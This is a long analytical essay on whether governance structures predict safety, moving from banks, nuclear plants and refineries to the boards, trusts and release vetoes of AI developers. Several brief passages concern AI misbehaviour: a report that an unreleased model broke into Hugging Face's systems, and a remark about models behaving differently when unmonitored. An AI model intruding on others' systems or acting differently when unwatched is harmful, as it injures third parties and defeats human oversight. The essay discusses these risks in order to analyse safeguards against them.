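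The Corporate Governance Quotient, perhaps the best known of the four, had virtually no predictive power for any outcome. Before adjustment for other company characteristics, better scores were even associated with more class-action lawsuits. *Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010), the published version of the study, concludes that the commercial ratings did not give shareholders useful information. Many directors nonetheless took the ratings seriously, and some managers apparently changed company practices to raise their scores. A badly validated score can therefore encourage companies to copy the outward forms of good governance, when it ought to expose such copying.

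*How important is corporate governance?* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2023) tested whether the rating firms had combined good information badly. It used machine learning, which can find complicated interactions that a fixed formula misses. Its models used over a hundred governance features, including takeover defences, executive pay and directors' expertise, and were tested on data not used to train them. For almost every outcome, from lawsuits to business failure, governance features added nothing to predictions based on ordinary company characteristics.

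Gow and colleagues studied features that are easy to measure, and they concede that harder-to-observe ones may matter more. Governance could also work through company characteristics already in the model, for example by keeping debt low, and its contribution would then not show up separately in the results. *Corporate governance performance ratings* (Svanberg, 2022) offers some more hopeful evidence. It rates companies on whether they comply with their governance responsibilities, which is closer to measuring conduct than to counting structures, and reports that ratings of this kind have predictive validity.

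### What workers at nuclear plants know

Staff surveys can reveal behaviour that no charter describes. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a summer 2010 survey of workers at 63 US nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating. It drew 2,876 usable responses, about 46 per site. Its 60 statements covered topics such as whether managers reward people for reporting problems and whether safety takes priority over production. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared them with plant records for 2010 and 2011.

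| Plant record | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Level of extra regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Power output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
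| Workers' injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

A negative figure means that sites with a better culture score had fewer problems. With 63 sites, figures weaker than about 0.25 could easily be chance. The 2011 column is more useful to an investor, because a survey that only reflects current problems comes too late. But it does not prove that culture caused the later results, since a badly run plant may have both unhappy staff and recurring faults.

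These relationships are real but weak. If survey scores and plant records both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 per cent of plants in the better-performing half score above the median on culture, compared with about 40 per cent in the worse half. An above-median score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, no better than the imaginary safety committee's. The strongest correlation in the table, 0.45, gives a ratio of just under 2.

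Scores for a "questioning attitude", which covers whether staff promptly identify and report hazards, had some of the most consistent links with plant performance, while scores for personal responsibility had few. Nearly everyone agreed that raising concerns was their own job, with an average answer of 6.5 out of 7, so that question could hardly separate good plants from bad ones. Staff at an AI company would presumably also say that they care about safety, so investors would probably learn little by asking them.

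Investors mostly meet managers, but whom they ask about safety culture matters. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always had a rosier view of it than the people doing the work.

### Texas City and the wrong number

The blank result for injuries in 2010 was unsurprising given what had been written about BP's refinery at Texas City. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

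The panel's 2007 report distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which are common and easy to count. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks, where failures are rare but can kill many people at once. BP tracked injury rates closely and took their improvement as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. But the two kinds of safety depend on different protections, such as hard hats and pressure alarms, so progress in one was almost no evidence of progress in the other.

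In January 2005, about two months before the explosion, consultants completed a study at Texas City for which they had surveyed and interviewed workers. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, the consultants found widespread fear of a catastrophic accident. The workers' accurate sense of the danger was better information than the headline safety figure, which suggested the site was safer than it was.

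AI developers can also easily count offensive replies, user complaints and hours of downtime, and managers can reduce all three within a year. These counts don't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unmonitored. An investor who hears that "safety incidents" fell by half needs to know which kinds of incident the company counted.

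### A missing officer and an ignored limit

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the bank had no permanent successor until around the end of the year. In March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

On Ellul and Yerramilli's index, the vacant risk officer post would have lowered the bank's score before it collapsed. But the vacancy was probably more a symptom than the cause. In 2020 and 2021, when it still had a risk officer, the bank bought most of the securities that later ruined it. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, it had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since at least 2017. In April 2022, managers changed a model assumption, which reduced the reported risk without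 any change in the securities the bank held.

Outsiders had trouble reading the signs in time. The bank gave the dates of the officer's departure in a shareholder document only about a week before it failed. The same document showed that the board's risk committee had met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Because a committee also meets more often when things are going wrong, the number of meetings means little unless outsiders know what prompted them. The increase was therefore not necessarily the excellent sign that the figures from the 2008 crisis would suggest.

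Credit Suisse's risk controls looked sound on paper. The bank had a chief risk officer on its executive board, limits on its exposure to each client, and a committee to review clients whose positions had grown too large. In March 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, could not pay what it owed on a set of concentrated bets.

The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and found no fraud, but it found that people had seen the problem and failed to deal with it. In 2020 Archegos brought in about $17.5 million of revenue, while the bank's own estimate of its potential exposure to Archegos was more than ten times the limit. The committee discussed the client that September and wanted tougher terms, but Archegos was still on the old ones when it came up again the following March. Meanwhile, a former manager of the Archegos relationship had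 taken charge of monitoring client risk inside the business. In the last weeks before the default, as Archegos's positions rose in value, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion that the bank could have tried to keep as protection.

An investor could have discovered the vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank by asking who the chief risk officer was. The same question would have drawn a reassuring answer at Credit Suisse, where the more useful evidence was the record of when the bank broke its risk limits and what managers did about each breach. No one outside the bank had that record.

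### Specific measures against general scores

Two studies suggest that measures of the risk function predict trouble better than general governance scores. The fairest comparison puts both in the same model, for the same companies and the same outcome. Ellul and Yerramilli tested their index of the risk function alongside the G-index, a widely used count of the provisions that protect managers from a takeover. Their index was still associated with lower tail risk, while the G-index had no detectable relation to it. Aebi and colleagues also found no relation between the G-index and their outcome in a model where the risk officer's reporting line mattered.

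So the answer from banking is a qualified yes. One reason for caution is that both teams chose their measures after the crisis, when everyone already suspected that risk management had failed. Aebi and colleagues collected 19 governance variables, enough that one might well look significant by chance, although they had predicted that the reporting line would matter. No one seems to have tested the risk officer's pay and reporting line on fresh data, the kind of test that general governance features failed.

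The useful measures tended to capture how much power the risk function had or how active it was. Researchers learned little from whether a risk office or committee existed, even though that is a specific fact. Ellul and Yerramilli also could not tell which part of their index accounted for their results. When they split it into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither half alone reproduced all the results.

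### How far this carries over to AI

There are too few frontier developers to repeat these studies on them. Only twelve had published safety frameworks when METR compared them. With twelve companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the strongest overall correlation in the nuclear table was 0.45. Even if safety culture mattered as much at AI companies as at nuclear plants, a study of all twelve would probably fail to detect it.

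There is also no outcome data yet to compare with AI companies' governance. The bank researchers had sixteen years of share prices spanning two crises, but any AI study would have to rely on smaller events, as the nuclear researchers did. Texas City shows the danger of choosing those events for convenience. Share prices would be a particularly bad substitute, because a developer could do grave harm to people who own none of its shares, and a risk function that protects the company's value might do little to protect them.

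A bank's risk officer also has better measurements. A bank measures its exposure to a client in dollars, and everyone at Credit Suisse could see that the figure was over the limit. A safety chief at an AI company has test results whose meaning specialists dispute, so the same seniority and the same reporting line to the board may provide less protection. The conflict of interest is at least as strong, because the chief executive of a developer racing its rivals to release a model has as much reason to discount bad news as any banker had in 2006.

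The sizes of these effects therefore probably won't carry over to AI companies, though the direction may. It seems reasonable to think better of a company whose safety chief has high rank, pay close to that of other top executives and direct access to the board, and to think worse of one that leaves the post empty. A large change of mind is harder to justify, since none of the overall nuclear correlations is strong enough to support even a likelihood ratio of 2.

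## What boards must oversee and who can stop a release

A safety chief's direct access to the board is useful only if the board can act on a warning. Directors need the legal power to stop a release, and they need to hear of the danger beforehand. The power to appoint and remove directors also matters, because whoever holds it can replace directors who ignore a warning.

The power to choose a company's directors and the power to veto a release may belong to different people. Suppose the people who choose the directors learn on Monday that the company will release a dangerous model on Friday. They would have to remove directors, find replacements, brief them and wait for the new board to vote, and by then customers would probably be using the model. Someone with a veto could stop the release in an afternoon, but only if they knew about the danger.

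Anthropic and many other large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board in charge of a company's business. A majority of directors can therefore normally order the chief executive to hold back a product, even if no company document mentions releases. They can also dismiss a chief executive who refuses.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

At most listed companies, people who own more shares have more votes. Anthropic has largely separated ownership from voting power with five classes of shares, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports the same basic division of power, based on the final prospectus that replaced that filing in November.

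| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
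| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder questions. The founders win it even if every other shareholder opposes them. According to the October filing, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the time of the filing, each of the seven founders owned about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away nearly all of those shares and still hold a majority of the votes.

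If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their special share follows the split among the Class A votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only one group would normally come up for election each year, so outsiders would need longer to replace the board.

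The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, but Zinner reports that one of the four requires an additional approval. An investor should find out whose, because if the founders or their allies can refuse a candidate, the trust freely chooses only three directors, which is less than a majority.

Vacancies are the other complication. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over a release that autumn, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have cast the deciding vote, even though the other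 directors were supposed to be checking his decision.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Four of the five trustee seats were filled when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The members' careers seem to fit that description, though this does not mean they would misjudge a clear warning.

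The trust has no general veto over releases. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the October filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Similarly, Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expects the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, and to influence whether leaders have reason to test models carefully.

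*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried in German by Bilanz, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Other accounts describe specific powers that are narrower. According to loops, the charter before the listing entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees can then press their directors to object, but notice alone doesn't let them block the action. The trust's nearest equivalent to a veto is its approval of certain risk reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic wrote and can revise.

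The trustees could stop an ordinary release against the chief executive's wishes only by persuading a majority of the board or replacing enough directors to create one. Kevin Frazier, a law academic quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), had seen no explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board. The board can still intervene under its general legal powers, but without such a requirement the directors have to know when to ask about a release.

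Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Running a drug company is useful preparation for weighing test data against a launch date, but running one that large also limits the time Narasimhan can give the committee. Neither man is an AI specialist, so the committee depends heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell it and how clearly they explain it.

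### Who can change or end the trust

If someone else can abolish the trust, its directors may hesitate to use their majority against that person's interests. Published descriptions of who can abolish the trust have changed over the years.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who advised on the trust's design, described a supermajority of stockholders as a safeguard against the trustees. The required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (June 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

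But loops found no clause in the company charter, as amended that September, that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shares. Any way of ending the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

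Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust after the listing. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because changes need substantial agreement from several parties. The two accounts are compatible. According to Popular AI, the employees' Class E shares vote on specified protections. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans for those shares to break ties on some corporate issues. So the founders probably cannot remove the trust's powers alone, but may be able to if the staff agree.

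That is an inference from commentary, mostly on the October filing, and it leaves the exact vote unsettled. Only the final charter's amendment clauses and the trust agreement can settle it. An investor should check them for the size of the required majority, whether the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards it, and whether the trustees can refuse an amendment. Depending on those terms, the trust could be a firm check on the founders or an arrangement that lasts only while they support it.

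### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26 per cent of the business, Stokel-Walker reports, but it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. This gives it more power over appointments than Anthropic's trust has.

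OpenAI also has a clearer veto over releases. That same month it signed an agreement with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. Under the agreement, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can overrule that decision without first replacing anyone.

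It is harder to judge whether the foundation would stop a release, because many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. A director who helped approve a launch for the company could later have to stop it for the foundation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

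OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led a research team at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Both can read a technical report critically, and Christiano's observer role means he may hear about a planned launch early enough to question it. The committee still relies on the company's staff for test results.

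OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI might ask them to modify its structure if it hindered a stock market listing at a reasonable valuation. That would at least require a public official's consent. Anthropic's trust rests on private documents, and no state official has a comparable agreement to enforce.

### The removal of Sam Altman

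OpenAI's earlier board tested its formal power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. At the time, the nonprofit controlled the business completely. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and no investor could vote a director out.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they told almost no one in advance and gave the staff little explanation. Microsoft offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Many of them expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

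So the board could dismiss the chief executive but could not run the company without its staff. Any AI developer's board has the same problem, because most of the company's value depends on researchers who can leave within weeks. Staff loyalty can also be a check on management, since employees who believed that a chief executive had hidden a dangerous test result might side with the board.

The episode is poor evidence about what would happen in that case, because the dispute may not have been about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune, however, describes the firing as reportedly driven in part by safety worries. WilmerHale's finding carries considerable weight because the firm examined more than 30,000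 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The review also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. If they had recorded their concerns, questioned executives and lined up a successor, they would have had more to show the staff than one phrase about candour, and the outcome might have been different.

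Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the removal, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. The directors could have ordered a delay to the company's most important product release if they had known about it beforehand.

If Anthropic's founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust, the trustees' protection depends on people who own stock, work for the founders and may admire them. During OpenAI's crisis, its staff overwhelmingly backed the chief executive against a board that existed to protect the mission. Anthropic's staff might choose differently, especially in a dispute that really was about safety, but investors should not assume they would be neutral.

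### Companies under their founders' control

Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), and is chief executive and chair. The board could legally order him to withhold a model, but he could then vote to replace the directors. Because he runs the company, he can learn about a danger as early as anyone at the top. He can stop a release faster than any trust or committee if he takes the danger seriously, but if he doesn't, nobody else has a secure power to stop it.

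Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half the votes between them, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. They can elect the whole board if they vote together. If they disagreed, neither could block the other's choice of directors alone, because the remaining shareholders' votes would decide the outcome. Neither founder is chief executive, and a warning from Google DeepMind has to pass through that unit's leaders and Alphabet's management before it reaches the directors.

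SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in early 2026, and Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX's directors have to consider AI models alongside rockets and satellites, where failures can also kill people or cost billions. xAI began as a benefit corporation with a stated public purpose, but nobody outside the company had the power to make it keep that status. It dropped the status in 2024 without announcing the change, as CNBC later reported.

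| Company | Who appoints directors | Who can stop a release | Where knowledge may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust appoints four, the founders' share decides three | Executives, or a majority of the board | Trustees and part-time directors rely on briefings |
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints all | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee | The committee relies on company staff |
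| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, or a board he can replace | Staff may hesitate to bring him bad news |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Executives, or a majority of the board | Warnings pass through several layers |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk, or a board he can replace | AI competes with other dangerous businesses for attention |

A formal veto held outside management, as at OpenAI, is the feature a careless company would be least likely to accept, so it is somewhat stronger evidence than a right to appoint directors. But it still counts only as an assigned role in the earlier ranking of evidence. A record of the committee questioning launches, or delaying or refusing one, would be stronger evidence.

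### What the law requires directors to watch

Directors also have a legal duty to try to find out about serious risks. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He wrote that such a claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

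Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a strict version of the test in 2006. A plaintiff must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or that they had a system and consciously ignored the information it produced. Carelessness is not enough, because the directors must have acted in bad faith, which roughly means they knew they were neglecting their duty.

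These suits are usually derivative, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or persuade a judge that asking would be pointless because too many directors face a real threat of liability or lack independence. Plaintiffs often start by demanding the board's minutes, which can show what the directors did and didn't discuss.

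The board's minutes were decisive in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its factories for a time and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several warnings of contamination, but the minutes contained no evidence that anyone had told the directors.

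A lower court dismissed the claim, noting that Blue Bell had to follow food safety rules and that inspectors visited. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019, reasoning that managers' efforts to follow regulations did not mean the board had tried to oversee food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million.

The claim against Boeing followed two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and received only occasional reports from managers who chose what to include. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a problem of publicity and profit. In 2021 the court allowed the claim to proceed on both grounds, that the board had no system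 for overseeing safety and that it ignored the warning from the first crash. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

In the McDonald's case, shareholders accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held in January 2023 that senior officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight within their own area and must pass serious warnings upwards. Five weeks later it dismissed the claim against the directors. They had known about the problem but responded with new policies, training and outside advice, and the plaintiffs could not establish bad faith by showing that this response was disappointing.

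### How the duty might apply to AI

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a claim that directors breached this duty by failing to oversee the risks of AI. The closest case involving a major developer was about privacy. Meta's shareholders sought billions of dollars from Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers over Facebook's handling of users' data, but the parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so the judge never decided whether the defendants were liable.

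A plaintiff could argue that preventing catastrophic misuse is mission critical for an AI developer, as food safety was for the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The argument would fit Anthropic better than Alphabet, where AI is one business among several. The McDonald's ruling might also apply to an executive in charge of AI safety who learned of a dangerous result and kept it from the board.

A harder obstacle is that courts separate illegal conduct from business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because the duty of oversight did not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued its directors after hackers used its products to break into customers' systems, and lost in 2022. They alleged that the board's committees had not reported to the full board on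 cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge thought the oversight was poor but saw no bad faith, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law.

Releasing a powerful model is not illegal in itself, so a suit over an AI disaster might meet the same objection. The new state laws weaken that objection. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if managers skipped a promised test and the directors knew but did nothing, shareholders could point to a broken law. A developer that exactly followed an inadequate framework would be much harder to sue.

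The place of incorporation also affects which shareholders can sue on a company's behalf. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas law now lets listed companies bar these derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set share of the stock, up to 3 per cent. In a company as large as SpaceX, few outside shareholders would qualify.

### Why meeting the legal duty proves little

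A board can meet this duty with modest arrangements. It can set up a committee, put safety on the agenda a few times a year, receive reports and record some response to serious warnings. The imaginary committee that read in April about the dangerous model released in March would probably meet the duty. It had a reporting system, and its directors did not consciously ignore the warning, because it reached them only after the release.

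Suppose 99 per cent of capable boards and 95 per cent of incapable ones meet the legal standard. An investor who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company is capable should raise that to only about 31 per cent on learning that its board complies, but cut it to about 8 per cent on learning that it doesn't. These percentages are invented, but failure will be stronger evidence than compliance under any standard that punishes only bad faith. A legal opinion that the board has met its duty is therefore of little use to an investor, but a serious oversight claim that survives a motion to dismiss deserves attention.

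Courts also enforce this duty mainly after the damage is done. Blue Bell customers and passengers on Boeing planes had died before any judge examined the boards' minutes, and the settlements paid the companies, not the victims' families. The prospect of a suit may still improve boards' habits, because directors who know a court could read their minutes have a reason to discuss the main danger in their business and ask managers for regular reports. Some may record the discussion mainly to protect themselves, and an outsider could struggle to detect this from the minutes alone.

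### Protecting a mission or protecting insiders

Anthropic says in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of its mission. The argument for giving them and the trust so much power is that ordinary shareholders might punish a company for delaying a profitable model. If investors can replace the board, even a careful chief executive may release the model to keep their job. The 2008 crisis gives this argument some support, since banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse. Insulating the board from shareholders can also stop a buyer from acquiring the company and abandoning its safety policies.

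The opposing view is that the same provisions protect the people in charge from critics of their performance. Most large US companies now elect every director each year, but Anthropic plans staggered terms once the founders' share lapses. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee, which receives notice before the trust appoints a trustee. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier says their involvement could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence, and calls the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

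Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, US technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not explain the difference, because founders with strong prospects may find it easier to demand extra votes. Nor do high returns show that a company manages catastrophic risk well, since it can reward its shareholders for three years while taking risks that would fall mainly on other people.

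Public benefit status helps less than its name suggests, because in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing of interests it requires. At a listed company, they must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a model might harm have no such right unless they own enough stock.

Critics also disagree about whether anyone should be able to remove the guardians of a mission. AI Lab Watch saw stockholders' apparent power to abolish Anthropic's trust as a reason to think the trust was powerless. Fried worries about guardians whom nobody can remove, and a paper described in Fortune argues that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's because investors could end the trust. A power to remove trustees would be valuable if they became incompetent or pursued their own aims, but it could also be used against them when they were the only people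 resisting a dangerous release. Requiring a very high voting threshold and a long delay would still allow bad trustees to be removed and would make misuse less likely, since shareholders could not use the power in the week of a launch.

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking which provisions would help if the founders themselves wanted to release a dangerous model. The founders' share would not help, and it would make them harder to remove. Staggered terms would protect sitting directors whether or not they were careful. The trust could help because it is the only part of the structure that gives people other than the founders control of a majority of board seats, but those seats must be filled and the directors in them must learn of the planned release in time. Anthropic therefore has a stronger case that its structure protects its mission from outside shareholders than from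 its founders. The trustees left a board seat empty from May until at least October, which left the trust without its majority and was a small but real sign that they were not guarding that power closely.

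## How a warning becomes a decision, and who does the work

Directors and trustees can act on a danger only after someone lower in the company has noticed it, understood it and reported it. Outsiders rarely see this happen, but in August 2026 OpenAI described one case in some detail. Its staff had been testing the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra did so well that the company could not rule out that it had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework.

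### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's staff begin with tests they can run on every new model, and decide in advance what score means a model may have crossed a threshold. According to OpenAI, some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. After a high score, staff turn to evidence that is slower and more expensive to gather, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and tests by outside specialists.

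Somebody then has to interpret the evidence. OpenAI calls this a holistic judgment, so people who want a launch could argue a bad result away. The company has sometimes made that harder by treating a model as over the threshold when it could not rule this out. It began treating Astra this way on 7 August and took precautions for 25 days before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level, on 1 September.

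Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation. The chief executive or his delegate then decides whether to release the model, unless the foundation's safety committee intervenes. The advisory group cannot veto the release. Investors should ask whether, if the group misreads a result, the tester who produced it can reach the safety committee without going through the chief executive.

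When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk of a model, it writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Suppose the reasoning relies on a filter that blocks nearly all requests for attack code. If hackers publish a way around the filter, one of those conditions is met, and staff know to reopen the decision. This record is more useful to an auditor than an approval without reasons, because later events can show that the reasoning was wrong.

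In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Documentation would then start earlier, which matters because a model can do damage inside the company long before anyone proposes to sell it. OpenAI calls full safety cases for training an "aspirational north star", so investors should not assume that it already writes them.

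Some warnings require action before a committee can meet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what happens when automated monitoring detects that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not have to prove that something is wrong or reach the chief executive first. How often they have paused an activity would be better evidence of how the company handles these warnings than the rule itself.

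### What OpenAI did about Astra

After the first Astra results, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company promised to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI tested its safeguards more heavily and tightened security for its more capable models. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

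OpenAI gives two reasons for these measures: the Astra result and a recent incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slowing down after an embarrassing breach is weaker evidence that a developer will act on warnings than slowing down because of a test score alone.

The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* makes a sharper criticism: OpenAI said it would hold back until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it had never published that standard. The company could therefore follow its process perfectly, with its safety committee reviewing the outcome, and outsiders would still not learn whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody can write detailed safeguards for abilities no model has yet had, and that attackers would also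 read whatever it published. But it could have published the criteria in outline before it needed them.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish less about the path of a single result.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety staff, sometimes with outside experts | Staff experts | Staff who run early warning evaluations |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, who draft the risk report | No named body |
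| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and a designated officer | No named person |
| Power to overrule | The foundation's safety committee | A majority of the board | Alphabet's management and board |
| Written record | Reasons for accepting the risk | Risk report every three to six months | Response plan and safety case |

Anthropic needs two approvals where OpenAI needs one, so in principle the designated officer can block a report that the chief executive wants to approve. That power is little use if the officer would be fired for using it. Anthropic's regular reports suit risks that build up slowly, but an investor should want to know how an alarming result that arrives a week after one report would reach the officer and the chief executive before the next.

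### Three lines and four duties

Many banks and listed companies divide risk work into what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls three lines. People who take risks, such as engineers who train a model and managers who launch it, are responsible for controlling those risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, so that nobody has to assess their own work.

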